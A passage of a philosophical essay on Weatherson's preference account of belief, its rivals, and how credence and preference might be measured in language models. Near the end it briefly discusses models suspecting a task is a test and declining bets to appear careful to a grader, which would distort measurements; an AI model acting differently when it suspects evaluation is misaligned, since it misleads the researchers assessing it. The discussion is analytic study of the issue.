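If there had been only 68 claims, her credence in their conjunction would have been about 0.505, and this calculation would not have ruled out any of her beliefs. She could then lose all 68 by adopting one more claim and considering whether the whole list is true. In general, if she has the same credence c in each of n independent claims, she can keep her beliefs only if cⁿ is above 1/2. For 10 claims, c must be above about 0.933, and for 300, above about 0.9977. The account therefore has something like a threshold that rises with the number of claims a person considers together.

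A defender could say that the woman must give up something, because she cannot believe a conjunction she thinks is probably false. But closure does not require her to give up every claim. Under the definition, she loses them all because she is equally confident in each, so there is no reason to keep one instead of another. Pollock's principle of collective defeat gives the same result for the same reason. The beliefs also return once she stops thinking about the list as a whole.

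### Whether the negation is salient

The definition may rule out far more beliefs than this. Someone who wonders whether p and q are both true also seems to wonder whether at least one of them is false. If so, the negation of the conjunction is salient. It is also consistent with p, because q might be the false one, so it is active relative to p. We then have to ask whether supposing p changes any preferences given that p and q are not both true.

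Suppose that p and q are independent and that a person has a credence of c in each. The credence in p given that they are not both true is

Pr(p | not both) = c(1 − c)/(1 − c²) = c/(1 + c).

Given that p and q are not both true, the person's credence in p is about 0.412 when c is 0.7, and about 0.497 when c is 0.99. It is below 1/2 for every c below 1, so on this supposition the person does not prefer believing p. If p is supposed as well, the credence in p is 1, and the person does prefer believing it. Because supposing p changes a preference, the person does not believe p, however confident of it they are. The same is true of q.

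The problem arises whether or not the claims are independent. Given that p and q are not both true, the credences in them add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be above 1/2. If neither claim entails the other, the person believes at most one of them. For example, suppose the claims are independent, with credences of 0.99 and 0.6. On the supposition that they are not both true, these credences become about 0.975 and 0.015, so the person can believe only the first claim. The same problem arises for longer lists, because we can suppose that all but two of the claims are true and that at least one claim on the list is false. The remaining two are then in the same position as p and q.

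On this reading, a person considering whether two such claims are both true can believe each of them only if certain that both are. The closure theorem would still be correct but would apply to hardly any beliefs. This consequence is worth examining, but it is not an established refutation because it depends on how we understand "salient".

Weatherson calls a proposition salient if the agent is considering whether it is true. Considering whether a proposition is true seems to involve considering whether it is false, which suggests that its negation is salient too. His definition of a relevant proposition also treats a proposition and its negation alike, and when he restates the old theory in *Belief*, he replaces active propositions with the yes-or-no questions a person is interested in, to which "no" is a possible answer. But he plainly intended people to be able to believe things while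 thinking about them, and his proof never uses the negation of a salient proposition.

He could stipulate that only the affirmative proposition counts. But then what a person believes could depend on whether they ask "Are these both right?" or "Is one of these wrong?" He could also exclude suppositions that the person does not take seriously, as he does in defining relevance. When c is 0.99, the person has a credence of only about 0.02 that the claims are not both true. But they are wondering about exactly this, so it would be odd to say they do not take it seriously. If we excluded it because its probability is so low, we would need a level below which possibilities do not count, which looks like another threshold. The newer theory avoids the difficulty because it does not compare preferences given other active propositions.

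### What people have not considered

The theorem covers only salient propositions. In the example with two claims at 0.7, if the agent has not thought about the conjunction, the options that count when we ask about p or q do not include believing the conjunction. The agent can then believe each claim without believing the conjunction, as on the Lockean account.

A person can also have inconsistent beliefs as long as they do not consider them together. Suppose again that exactly one of three suspects broke the window, and that a woman with nothing at stake has a credence of 2/3 in the innocence of each. The definition implies that when she is not thinking about the suspects, she believes of each one that they are innocent. If she starts to consider the first two, she no longer believes either of them innocent, because supposing that one is innocent lowers her credence in the other's innocence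 to 1/2, and she then no longer prefers to believe it.

Weatherson thinks closure should apply only to propositions people are considering. He points out that Stalnaker speaks of agreeing to premises and objecting to a conclusion, which are things people do with propositions they are considering. We can't infer from Stalnaker's remark what someone must believe about a conclusion that has never occurred to them.

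He adopts a principle from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986), that people have a reason to believe whatever they recognise their view to imply logically. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Harman explains in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) why the principle should not be stronger. If a person's beliefs imply something absurd, it may be better to give up one of the beliefs than to accept the conclusion. Even a harmless conclusion may not be worth drawing, because the mind is finite and it would be irrational to fill it with trivial consequences.

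Weatherson compares an unexplored implication of someone's beliefs to a dirty bathroom, which needs cleaning but not necessarily now. An attic may never be worth cleaning for its own sake, but anyone who goes up there for another reason should bring down some of the rubbish. Similarly, people can ignore the consequences of their beliefs until those consequences come up, and then they should deal with them. He also borrows Gilbert Ryle's contrast between walking along a path and building it. A finished argument is easy to follow, but finding it takes effort, and there is little point in making that effort before anyone needs the argument.

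This is sensible advice for ordinary people, but it does not fit the agents in the theorem very well. Those agents have coherent credences, so their confidence already reflects every logical relation between the propositions. In the 0.7 example, the agent fails to believe the conjunction because its credence in the conjunction is only 0.49, not because it has yet to draw the inference.

Harman's worry about clutter does not justify the restriction either, because it applies only to explicit beliefs. He holds that people implicitly believe countless obvious consequences of their explicit beliefs, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, without having to store them. The preference account defines beliefs by patterns of preference, which need not take up extra memory.

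Weatherson admits that his arguments for the restriction are not conclusive. They rest partly on the lack of a plausible rival theory that has a stronger closure principle and does not treat belief as certainty. Leitgeb's later theory of stable belief is such a rival, though it has the drawback of making beliefs relative to a partition.

### Authors who think their claims are probably true

Christensen argues from the preface paradox that even closure among the propositions someone is considering is too strong. Weatherson replies that authors who do not believe the conjunction of their claims should not fully believe every claim, and should instead regard at least some as probably true. Christensen and Foley both stress the practical value of talking simply about what people believe, disbelieve or are unsure about. Weatherson answers that adding the categories "probably true" and "probably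 false" barely complicates this, and is much easier than giving every claim a precise probability. An author can then rate each claim as probably true and still be certain that the book contains a mistake.

Weatherson also doubts that authors believe everything they write. Following Ishani Maitra, he compares a historian to a detective who offers her best guess, that the butler committed the murder, and then states the details without further qualification. The detective need not believe her guess. She would still investigate other suspects, and she could later learn that she was right, which would be impossible if she already believed it. Weatherson suggests that scholars' assertions are implicitly qualified in a similar way. Travel guides are probably different, because their authors should say only what they believe, and he has the impression that they are much less likely to write modest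 prefaces.

Another part of the reply comes from Simon Evnine. Suppose a man believes that the stands at Fenway Park are green and that whatever Manny just said is false. Unknown to him, Manny just said that the stands are green. The man's beliefs are not inconsistent, because he does not have Manny's particular claim in mind. Most authors are in a similar position when they admit to mistakes, since they do not remember everything in their books. Christensen responds that we can easily imagine an author who remembers everything in her book, and that she would not have to think it free of error either. Weatherson answers that if we imagine away the limits of human memory, it is strange to insist that this author cannot manage five categories instead of three.

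The reply works best for speculative history and is less convincing for a guidebook whose author has checked each of the 100 opening times it lists. Her credence in each is 0.99, and the list is short enough for her to go through. By Weatherson's standard she should believe what she writes, but she has good reason to think the list contains a mistake. He says an author should regard at least some of her claims as probably true instead of believing them. Yet if the opening times are independent and make no difference to her choices, his definition implies that she believes none of them while she considers whether they are all correct.

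In Harman's version of the paradox, a rational person who can make mistakes ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false. Weatherson cannot reply that the person merely asserts the claims, because Harman is talking about beliefs. He can reply that nobody considers all their beliefs at once, which is a good answer within his theory. But Harman also thinks that someone who discovers an inconsistency and sees no easy way to remove it should sometimes live with it and try to isolate it. On Weatherson's account, a coherent person cannot do this while considering all the beliefs involved.

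In *Knowledge*, Weatherson adds that even a successful preface argument would not be enough for the Lockean. It might show that a rational person can sometimes knowingly believe two claims without believing their conjunction. But the Lockean account implies that such cases are common, and an unusual example cannot show that. This objection is fair, but a similar one applies to the 2005 account. If that account were right, people would often lose well-supported beliefs just by wondering whether several of them are all true. But the guidebook author does not seem to stop believing that the museum opens at ten when she wonders whether every time on her list is right.

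## Stakes, idle questions and other objections to the preference account

On the 2005 definition, the guidebook author can lose a belief by thinking about a whole list of claims at once. A person can also lose a belief by being offered a choice. Weatherson (2024) gives an example in *Interests* that uses the Red-Blue game, a simpler version of the game Morten played. Last night Anisa read in a reliable history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Today she plays the game. The red sentence is again that two plus two equals four, and the blue sentence is just that the battle took place in 1415. She picks one of the sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. She reasons that since the battle was in 1415, calling the blue sentence true is as good as any other play. She does so and wins.

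Weatherson thinks Anisa played irrationally. Good books contain occasional mistakes and people misremember dates, so she took a small risk, and choosing the red sentence would have paid just as much without the risk.

Suppose a more careful player has a credence of 0.99 in the date and 1 in the sum. The red sentence is worth $50 to her and the blue sentence $49.50 on average, so she prefers red. Given that the battle was in 1415, both are worth $50 and she is indifferent. Her ranking of two options she is considering changes when she supposes the date is right, so by the 2005 definition she does not believe that the battle was in 1415. Last night, with nothing to decide, she could have had the same credence and believed it. Choosing blue over red gains nothing if the date is right and loses $50 if it is wrong, so the stakes threshold is 50/(0 + 50), or 1.

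This does not mean she must be certain of everything she relies on. Weatherson points out that her knowledge of the rules is probably weaker than her knowledge of the date, because game shows sometimes fail to pay. Suppose her credence that the organisers will pay is 0.98, that this is independent of the date, and that she gets nothing from either choice if they don't pay. Red is then worth $49 and blue $48.51. If she supposes that the organisers will pay, the values rise to $50 and $49.50, but she still prefers red. On the preference account, she can therefore believe that they will pay, at a credence of 0.98, but not that the battle was in 1415, at 0.99. On a Lockean account with a threshold of 0.985, she can believe that the battle was in 1415 but not that they will pay.

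### Long odds and high stakes

Philosophers usually illustrate this dependence with examples in which someone could lose a great deal, but Weatherson holds that the size of the loss matters only in comparison with the gain. He describes Darja, who has read that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June 1914. She will win $50 if she can give the date, and she may look it up on her phone first. Suppose avoiding the effort of looking it up is worth 10 cents to her. Compared with looking it up, answering from memory gains her 10 cents if she is right and loses her $49.90 if she is wrong, so the stakes threshold is 49.90/50, or 0.998. If her credence is 0.99, she should look it up, and by the 2005 definition she does not believe that the assassination took place on that date.

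If we treat money as utility, multiplying all the sums by a thousand leaves the threshold the same. But a bet to win or lose $50,000 has a threshold of only 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.99 would accept it with or without supposing the date, so they could still believe the date. Weatherson says that people lose knowledge when the odds are long, and that high stakes matter because they nearly always come with long odds.

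He admits he has no clear intuition about whether Anisa or Darja knows the date. He argues instead that each of them would be making a mistake by relying on the date, and that the best explanation is that neither knows it. The argument therefore depends on how good the rival explanations are.

### Keeping the belief

A Lockean with a fixed threshold of 0.95 has a simple rival explanation. The careful player believes the date both before and during the game, but she should still choose red because it has the higher expected utility.

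The drawback is a looser connection between belief and action. The player's credence that the blue sentence will win her as much as any other play is about 0.99, so on this view she believes that it will, but she is right not to choose it. To predict or justify her choice, we have to look at her credences, and her belief is of little help.

Weatherson makes a similar objection to philosophers who think that Anisa knows the date throughout. He imagines a rational woman, Chamari, who refuses a bet that would give a baby one second of joy if the battle was in 1415 and condemn all of humanity to eternal misery if it was not. If she still knows the date, she should be able to state it. But to explain her refusal, she has to say that the battle might not have been in 1415. She ends up saying that it was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds incoherent.

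This is less of a problem for a Lockean theory of belief than for a theory of knowledge. People ordinarily say things like "I think it was in 1415, but it might not have been", and a Lockean can interpret this as expressing a high credence short of certainty.

Weatherson also denies that probabilities can explain every version of the game. Suppose the blue sentence is that 13 × 17 = 221. Anyone with coherent credences gives this a credence of 1, so choosing either sentence has the same expected utility. Yet it seems foolish to choose the multiplication over two plus two. The example is equally a problem for the 2005 definition, which Weatherson applied to agents with coherent credences.

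### Stella's bet

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, accept for the sake of argument that practical matters affect what people know, but reject the preference account's explanation. One of their objections uses what they call Stability, the principle that a fully rational agent does not change their beliefs purely because of a change in credences or preferences that has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true.

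Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it for a penny. If she values her life at $10 million, the bet is worth taking only if the odds that she is right are better than a billion to one. Suppose they are a hundred million to one. When someone offers her the bet, she prefers to decline, but given that steel is stronger, she prefers to accept. By the 2005 definition she has stopped believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, although she has learned nothing about either material.

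A change of taste can have the same effect. Sarah's friend has told her that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter. If the friend is wrong, it is peanut butter. Sarah can see that the middle sandwich is tuna. She has no allergies and likes almond butter best, then tuna, then peanut butter. Suppose her credence in what her friend said is 0.99, and she gradually comes to like almond butter less. Once her preference for almond butter over tuna is less than 1/99 as strong as her preference for tuna over peanut butter, she should take the tuna, and she also stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter.

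Ross and Schroeder stress that, on the preference account, a change in Sarah's tastes would itself be a change in what she believes about the fridge, not merely a cause of one. A defender can reply that Sarah's confidence is the same and only its role in her choices has changed. But it is odd to describe that change as no longer believing what her friend told her.

### How a person reasons

The preference account is based on which option a person prefers, and two people can reach the same preference by different reasoning. Ross and Schroeder's example is Renzo, who has to return a DVD within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time, while the Broadway train costs $2 but has an even chance of not stopping where he needs it to. Including the possible fine, the Broadway train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

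Renzo could also have worried that the scanner would reject his ticket and he would have to buy a second one. The probability of this is 0.0001 on either train. He then has four possibilities to consider instead of two. The Broadway train now costs him $4.5002 on average and the express $3.0003, so he makes the same choice after much wasted effort. Supposing that the scanner will accept his ticket does not change how he ranks the trains, so the 2005 definition implies that he believes it will. But he has just treated this as an open question by including the chance of rejection in his calculations.

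A hypothetical agent called Quirin treats a proposition as true in his reasoning when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher but still below 1, he treats the proposition as only extremely probable. Quirin is a problem for the Lockean account too. If belief requires a disposition to treat a proposition as true, no minimum credence can define belief for him, because he loses that disposition when his credence rises above 0.999999.

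Ross and Schroeder also argue that neither account explains why a false belief is incorrect. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a false claim can protest that they took no stand on whether it was true and allowed for the chance that it was not. Adjusting the threshold to their practical situation does not answer this protest. Williamson made a similar point about Lottie, and a defender of either account could borrow Dorst's reply that a reasonable credence can still be a mistaken belief. That reply lets us call the belief mistaken, but it does not explain why having a credence above the threshold should commit someone to the claim's truth.

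### A default disposition

Ross and Schroeder propose instead that believing p involves an automatic disposition to treat p as true in reasoning, which means evaluating the options by the same procedure one would use given p. When Renzo ignores the scanner, he treats it as true that his ticket will work. People have to do this with many uncertain propositions because they do not have time to consider every way a plan could fail. They also cannot always stop to work out whether a possibility is safe to ignore, since that reasoning would involve further possibilities to consider or ignore.

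The disposition is only a default, and a person can override it when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. If Sarah's guest has a severe peanut allergy, she will not give him the sandwich on the right just because her friend told her it was almond butter. On this account, she can still believe this while treating it as merely probable for this decision.

Ross and Schroeder can explain each of their examples this way. Stella keeps her belief because the bet overrides her disposition without removing it. They add that it would waste effort to drop a belief whenever the stakes rise and form it again when they fall. Renzo does not believe that the scanner will accept his ticket if he is disposed to always take the chance of rejection into account. A false belief is incorrect because it disposes a person to reason about a situation other than the actual one.

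Weatherson replies that their treatment of Stella has a cost of its own. He sets out six claims that cannot all be true once someone has offered her the bet:

1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She believes that if steel is stronger, she will win a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet.
3. If she believes both of these things and considers whether she will win a penny and lose nothing, she will believe that she will.
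4. She prefers winning a penny and losing nothing to getting nothing.
5. If she has that preference and believes that the bet will win her a penny and lose her nothing, she will take it.
6. She will not take the bet.

The example stipulates that Stella understands the bet and would like a penny, and if she is rational she will refuse. Weatherson concludes that she no longer believes steel is stronger. He concedes that this is not very intuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse. If she still had the belief, either she would fail to draw the obvious conclusion that the bet will bring her something she wants without any loss, or she would believe that conclusion and rationally refuse the bet anyway.

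Ross and Schroeder could answer that beliefs guide choices only when people are relying on them, and that Stella is not relying on this one. They already distinguish having a belief from occurrently believing it, which means having it actively in mind. This would make her refusal coherent, but her belief would then play no part in her choice. If Stella's credence meets a Lockean's threshold, the Lockean also has to give up the connection between belief and choice, because her credence that she will win a penny and lose nothing is as high as her credence about steel.

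### The cases that changed Weatherson's mind

Weatherson is still willing to say that Stella loses her belief. He gave up the 2005 definition partly because of other examples, including some in which nothing is at stake.

He imagines relaxing by a stream with nothing much to decide. His credence that the next die he rolls will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4 is 2/3. Since that is above 1/2, and supposing that the die will land on one of those numbers makes no difference to anything he is considering, the 2005 definition implies that he believes it will. He regards this as absurd, because he knows that the probability is only 2/3. The rule about preferring to believe stopped him from believing that Caesar had no breakfast, but it sets too low a standard for idle questions.

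Ross and Schroeder describe a case with a credence even closer to 1/2. Flip's credence is 0.5005 that an American penny will come up heads the next time a Lithuanian xylophonist tosses one. If nothing Flip is considering depends on this or bears on it, the definition implies that he believes it will come up heads. But surely he could have no opinion. The Lockean account does better here, since any threshold above 2/3 excludes both beliefs.

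Another problem arises when there are more than two options. Suppose Anisa can earn $100 by naming the first American woman to win an Olympic gold medal, instead of choosing a sentence for $50. She knows it was Margaret Abbott and gives that answer without comparing the red and blue sentences. But she was considering all three options, and if she had compared the two sentences, she would have preferred red. Weatherson counts this stable disposition as a preference. That preference disappears given the date of the battle, so the 2005 definition implies that she does not believe the date. This seems wrong, because she never made the comparison that would make the date matter.

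The most ordinary example is about shopping. David wants a can of chickpeas, and there are two within equal reach. He assumes that neither is past its expiry date. Let e be the small probability that a given can has expired, the same for both, and let h and l be the utilities of a good can and an expired one. Taking either can has an expected utility of

(1 − e)h + el.

David is therefore indifferent between them. If he supposes that the first can has not expired, taking it has a higher utility, h. He then prefers the first can, provided the supposition is not evidence about the second. Because the supposition changes his ranking, he does not believe that the first can is good, by the 2005 definition. By the same reasoning, he does not believe that the second is good either.

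This is not a high-stakes choice, and making e smaller does not help, because any chance above 0 that a can has expired is enough to break the tie. If the definition were right, people would lose well-supported beliefs whenever they chose between two equally good things, which happens several times in a trip to the supermarket.

### Weatherson's 2024 theory

Weatherson's replacement concerns what people start from when they deliberate, as well as what they conclude. It has two conditions, and he thinks that together they are roughly enough for belief:

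- **Taking p as given.** There is some possible decision in which the person is disposed to take p as given.
- **Answering the same way.** For every question the person is currently interested in, they are disposed to answer it in the same way whether or not they ask it on the assumption that p.

Weatherson explains the first condition with a choice between two free bets on baseball. One pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. The other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, and this is true in every possibility he considers. He takes the $60 bet because he expects it to pay more if the Red Sox win again, and expects neither bet to pay if they don't. A person takes p as given when they treat one option as dominating another, meaning that it might do better and cannot do worse, and p is true in all the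 possibilities they have considered.

Sully's friend Mack wonders whether it might have been 2005. He decides that it was very probably 2004, and also takes the $60 bet. The two friends make the same choice, but only Sully takes the date as given. The condition requires a person to be disposed to reason as Sully does in at least one possible decision, even if that decision is unlikely to arise.

The second condition requires that the person give the same answer for the same reasons whether or not they assume p, except that p itself may be one of the reasons when they do not assume it. Suppose someone asks a man who believes that the battle of Agincourt was in 1415 how many full centuries have passed since then. He works out that the answer is six. If the question begins "If the battle was in 1415", he gives the same answer by the same arithmetic, without having to supply the date himself.

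Unlike the 2005 definition and the Lockean account, this theory does not reduce belief to credence and preference. A person could have the same credence in a remembered baseball result and in the claim that a certain lottery ticket will lose, but be disposed to use only the baseball result as a starting point. Weatherson says the person believes the result but does not believe that the ticket will lose. The theory can thus explain the difference between Lottie and the newspaper reader, which a credence threshold could not.

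The theory also deals with the examples that troubled Weatherson. He would never ignore the possibility that a die will land on 5 or 6, so he does not believe it will land on one of the other numbers. Anisa can consider all her options without being interested in how the two worst compare. When David asks which can to take, he can answer by taking one, without implying that it is better than the other. If David instead asks which choice has the higher expected utility, Weatherson accepts the surprising result that David no longer knows the first can is good.

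Reasoning from a false belief goes wrong because it leaves out the actual situation. When Renzo worries about the scanner, he does not believe that his ticket will work, because he has asked himself how likely each possibility is, and his answer would change if he assumed that the ticket would work.

The careful player in the Red-Blue game still loses her belief in the date, because she thinks red is the better play but would be indifferent if she assumed the date. Anisa, as Weatherson first describes her, treats red and blue as equally good whether or not she assumes the date. He says she still believes the date, but irrationally. So rational belief depends on stakes even if some people keep their beliefs whatever the stakes. Weatherson thinks ordinary people's actual beliefs depend on stakes too, but he is much less confident of this.

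The theory makes belief depend on curiosity as well as on practical choices. Suppose a woman wonders exactly how probable it is that the battle was in 1415, and her answer is 0.99. If she assumed that it was in 1415, her answer would be 1. Because the two answers differ, the theory implies that she does not believe the date while the exact probability interests her. Weatherson welcomes this result because it explains why people should not reason from "the probability is exactly 0.99" to "it is true". But it makes belief awkward to measure, since asking a person for a precise credence may remove the belief that an investigator wanted to compare it with. A rougher question, such as whether the date is very likely, need not remove the belief.

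Friedman (2026), in *how do interests matter?*, doubts that practical and theoretical interests work in the same way. In the game, Anisa's wish for money matters as well as the question she asks, but when she wonders how likely it is that her book is right, the inquiry alone seems to remove her knowledge. Friedman also raises Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows that the left kidney is the diseased one but should still check the chart before operating. Weatherson agrees that the surgeon knows, and holds that people can have good reasons not to use something they know in a particular inquiry. Friedman replies that it is hard to tell this case from Anisa's, where Weatherson says the knowledge is lost.

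The 2005 definition gave clearer answers about what a person believed, because anyone could work them out from the person's credences, preferences and options, and what the person was considering. Those answers were often wrong. The new theory's answers are more plausible, but to apply it we need to know exactly which questions interest a person and how they reason about them, and their choices may not show either.

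### The Zen monk

*Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) discusses an example from Eriksson and Hájek (2007). A Zen monk looks across a valley, confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so he has no preference between taking and refusing any bet on the mountain.

On the Lockean account, if the monk's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, he believes that it is Everest. His lack of preferences makes no difference unless the threshold depends on how much he cares about truth and error.

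The preference account has more trouble. Whatever the monk supposes, he stays indifferent among his practical options, so every proposition is like the one about Caesar's breakfast. Without the repair about preferring to believe, the 2005 definition would imply that he believes everything. With the repair, it can give the right result about the mountain. But since nothing practical matters to him, it also allows him to believe that a die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, unless another question he is considering rules this out.

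The repair also assigns preferences to the monk, whom the example describes as having none. Weatherson can answer that these are theoretical preferences, which his rule derives from credence, and that the monk need not feel or act on them. If we insist that the monk is indifferent even between believing and not believing, the definition again implies that he believes everything.

Ross and Schroeder's account is easier to apply, because people also treat propositions as true when they are only trying to find something out. The monk might treat it as true that the mountain is Everest while working out which country lies beyond it. Weatherson's 2024 theory is harder to apply, because its first condition requires a possible decision in which the monk treats one option as better than another, which he never does while he is indifferent. He meets the condition only if we count what he would do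 if he came to care about something.

Elliott uses the monk to examine theories of credence rather than outright belief. Imagine two monks, Zee and Zed, who are indifferent to everything. Zee has a credence of 0.95 that the mountain is Everest, and Zed has a credence of 0.05. A bet that pays $1 if it is Everest is worth the same to both, because neither cares about the dollar. If such monks are possible, a person's preferences at a given time do not always determine their credences.

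The problem would remain even if nobody could be so indifferent. Elliott explains that on the usual decision theories, some people with preferences could have any of several different sets of credences that would lead to exactly the same preferences. But the example refutes only the view that present preferences always settle a person's credences, and Elliott doubts that many people have held that view. Ramsey, for instance, thought of a degree of belief as a cause of choices, and a cause can exist even when conditions prevent it from having its usual effect.

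The 2005 definition takes credences as given instead of deriving them from choices, so it can still distinguish the two monks. On both this definition and the Lockean account, Zee believes that the mountain is Everest and Zed does not. But someone who only watched the monks' choices could not tell which of them had the belief, and would have to ask.

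## What could count as credence and preference in an AI system

The two monks could tell us how confident they are. A language model can also give a number when asked, but its developers trained it to produce plausible text, so the number may not reveal much. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numerical settings, that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", the model should give "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write a reply, the system picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, then adjust it to favour replies that human or AI raters prefer.

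A model's context is the text it is working from, including its instructions and the conversation so far. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. This allows Yamin and colleagues to ask for a probability and a decision separately.

### Candidates for credence

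Next-token probabilities look like credences, but they are about text. A model might give "Sydney" a fair probability after "The capital of Australia is" only because many people make that mistake. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from tokens to propositions, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. We give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call this total as(p), and call the total for replies that dissent ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

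cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and other ways of assenting have 0.12, while "no" has 0.20 and other ways of dissenting have 0.02. The remaining 0.12 goes to replies that do neither, such as saying that an AI model cannot address the question. The credence in p is 0.66/0.88, or 0.75. The probability of "yes" alone would understate the credence because it omits other ways of assenting and counts evasive replies against p. Hofweber and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.54/0.74, or about 0.73.

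In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) reject a formula of the same form because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to p. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.05 each and "probably" 0.9, the formula yields a credence of 0.5, even though the model would nearly always reply "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out expressions of certainty so that we can ask whether a model's expressed certainty matches its credence. Leaving them out is reasonable for "I am quite sure that p", which they treat as an assent with a comment attached, but it doesn't help with a reply of just "probably".

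The probabilities also depend on things that have nothing to do with p. Keeling and Street point out that the same answer can have different probabilities depending on whether the question is "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" or "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Users can also change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If "yes" has 0.8 and "no" has 0.2 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1 and raises "yes" to about 0.94. It would be odd to say that the user has made the model more confident about the film. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary temperature is the one developers use in training, typically 1.

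Even at that temperature, the probability of "yes" may be a poor guide to confidence. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and wants to answer correctly. If we ask her a hundred times whether it will rain, and she has to say yes or no, she should say yes every time, because yes is more likely to be right given her credence. A model with the same credence that answered in the same way would have a probability of "yes" close to 1, so the formula would give it a credence close to 1 instead of 0.7.

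We could instead ask the system how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that the system picks its reply partly at random, so a single report cannot directly reveal a credence. This seems a minor problem, since people's reports also vary and an investigator can average many of them. A more serious worry is that a model may have learned how confident people usually sound on a subject, and may report that instead of its own credence. Good calibration, which means for example that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true, would not rule this out, because a system could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person.

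The remaining candidate is the odds at which the system acts. If it accepts bets on p when the stakes threshold is at most 0.6 and refuses them when it is higher, its choices fit a credence of about 0.6, provided we have its utilities right. For the same claim, the assent formula might give 0.98 and the system's stated confidence might be 0.8. With a Lockean threshold of 0.85, the system would then count as believing the claim on the assent formula but not on either of the other measures.

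Ramsey defined a degree of belief by its role in choice, which favours measuring a model's credence by the betting odds it accepts. Christensen's objection to that definition is a reason not to rely on the odds alone, because a credence should have other effects too. In a model, one of these would be a sincere report. Experiments that compare a model's reports with its choices are important because, if the two measures agree, we don't have to decide between them.

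### Options and payoffs

The preference account also requires options that are live and salient. A system that only responds to prompts can still answer, hedge, ask a question or decline. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), see no reason why a person who could act only by producing text would lack beliefs and desires. Many systems can do more than reply. Google's PaLM-E controls a robotic limb that can pick up a bag of crisps from a counter, and coding agents edit files, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

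An option is plausibly salient if the prompt lists it or the system mentions it in its written reasoning. Other options may also be salient, since written reasoning need not mention everything that affects a reply. Listing an option can create the same problem that Anisa faced in the Red-Blue game. On the 2005 definition, a prompt that offers a bet may remove the belief the investigator hoped to find. The investigator can at least rerun the task in a separate context without the bet.

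An investigator can find out what a model prefers given p by adding "suppose that p" to the prompt. Telling the model that p is true would be a different test, as the example of the cheating business partner showed.

It is less clear that payoffs mean anything to a model. Economists can use payments to reward people for reporting their credences honestly. For example, someone who announces a probability of x for a claim could receive $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. A person with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the money, and that it might not care about money even if it had a bank account.

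Payoffs in a prompt can still work as instructions. A company's buyer may not care about the company's money for its own sake, but his orders show which suppliers he thinks are reliable. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an AI agent's apparent desires depend on goals that a user has set. This seems a better reason to doubt that the agent has desires of its own than to doubt that it has beliefs. An investigator needs the choices to vary systematically with the payoffs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, study choices between two options with graded attributes, and ask whether these choices reflect an underlying structure or whether models merely imitate the reasons people give.

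A system may also treat the stakes as unreal because it suspects that the task is a test. This possibility sometimes appears in the written reasoning of language models. An unexplained offer of a bet would probably arouse more suspicion than a routine question about a patient.

Suspicion does not necessarily change the stakes threshold. Suppose a system gives a probability of s to a bet being real, and nothing depends on its choice if the bet is not real. Its expected gain and its expected loss are both multiplied by s, so the threshold is still l/(g + l). But the bet now matters less in comparison with anything else that training has rewarded, such as seeming careful to a grader. If declining has an additional value of b when the situation is a test, accepting is better only when

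c > (l + b(1 − s)/s) / (g + l).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the ordinary threshold is 0.8. If s is 0.1 and b is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.98. A system with a credence of 0.95 would then decline, and an investigator who took the stakes at face value would wrongly conclude that its credence was below 0.8.

### Belief and assertion

The preference for believing p over not believing it is the hardest part of the 2005 definition to find in a model. Weatherson derives this preference from credence with a rule that we could also apply to a model, using whichever measure of credence we trust. But the rule already counts too many of people's idle opinions as beliefs, and the problem would be worse for models. A model that is helping someone plan a dinner can answer thousands of questions about history that make no difference to the dinner. If none of these questions is salient or relevant,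 the rule implies that the model believes every one of these historical claims in which its credence is above 1/2.

We could look instead for a preference that shows in behaviour, such as preferring to assert p rather than say nothing. This would be close to Kaplan's definition of belief. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that such a preference could come from training, where raters can reward truthful replies. If training penalised a false answer four times as heavily as it rewarded a true one, it would favour answering only when the probability of being right was above 0.8.

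Models sometimes guess when they could say that they do not know the answer. If asserting something were the same as believing it, every wrong guess would be a false belief. But a model with a low threshold for answering can make the same guesses with little confidence in them.

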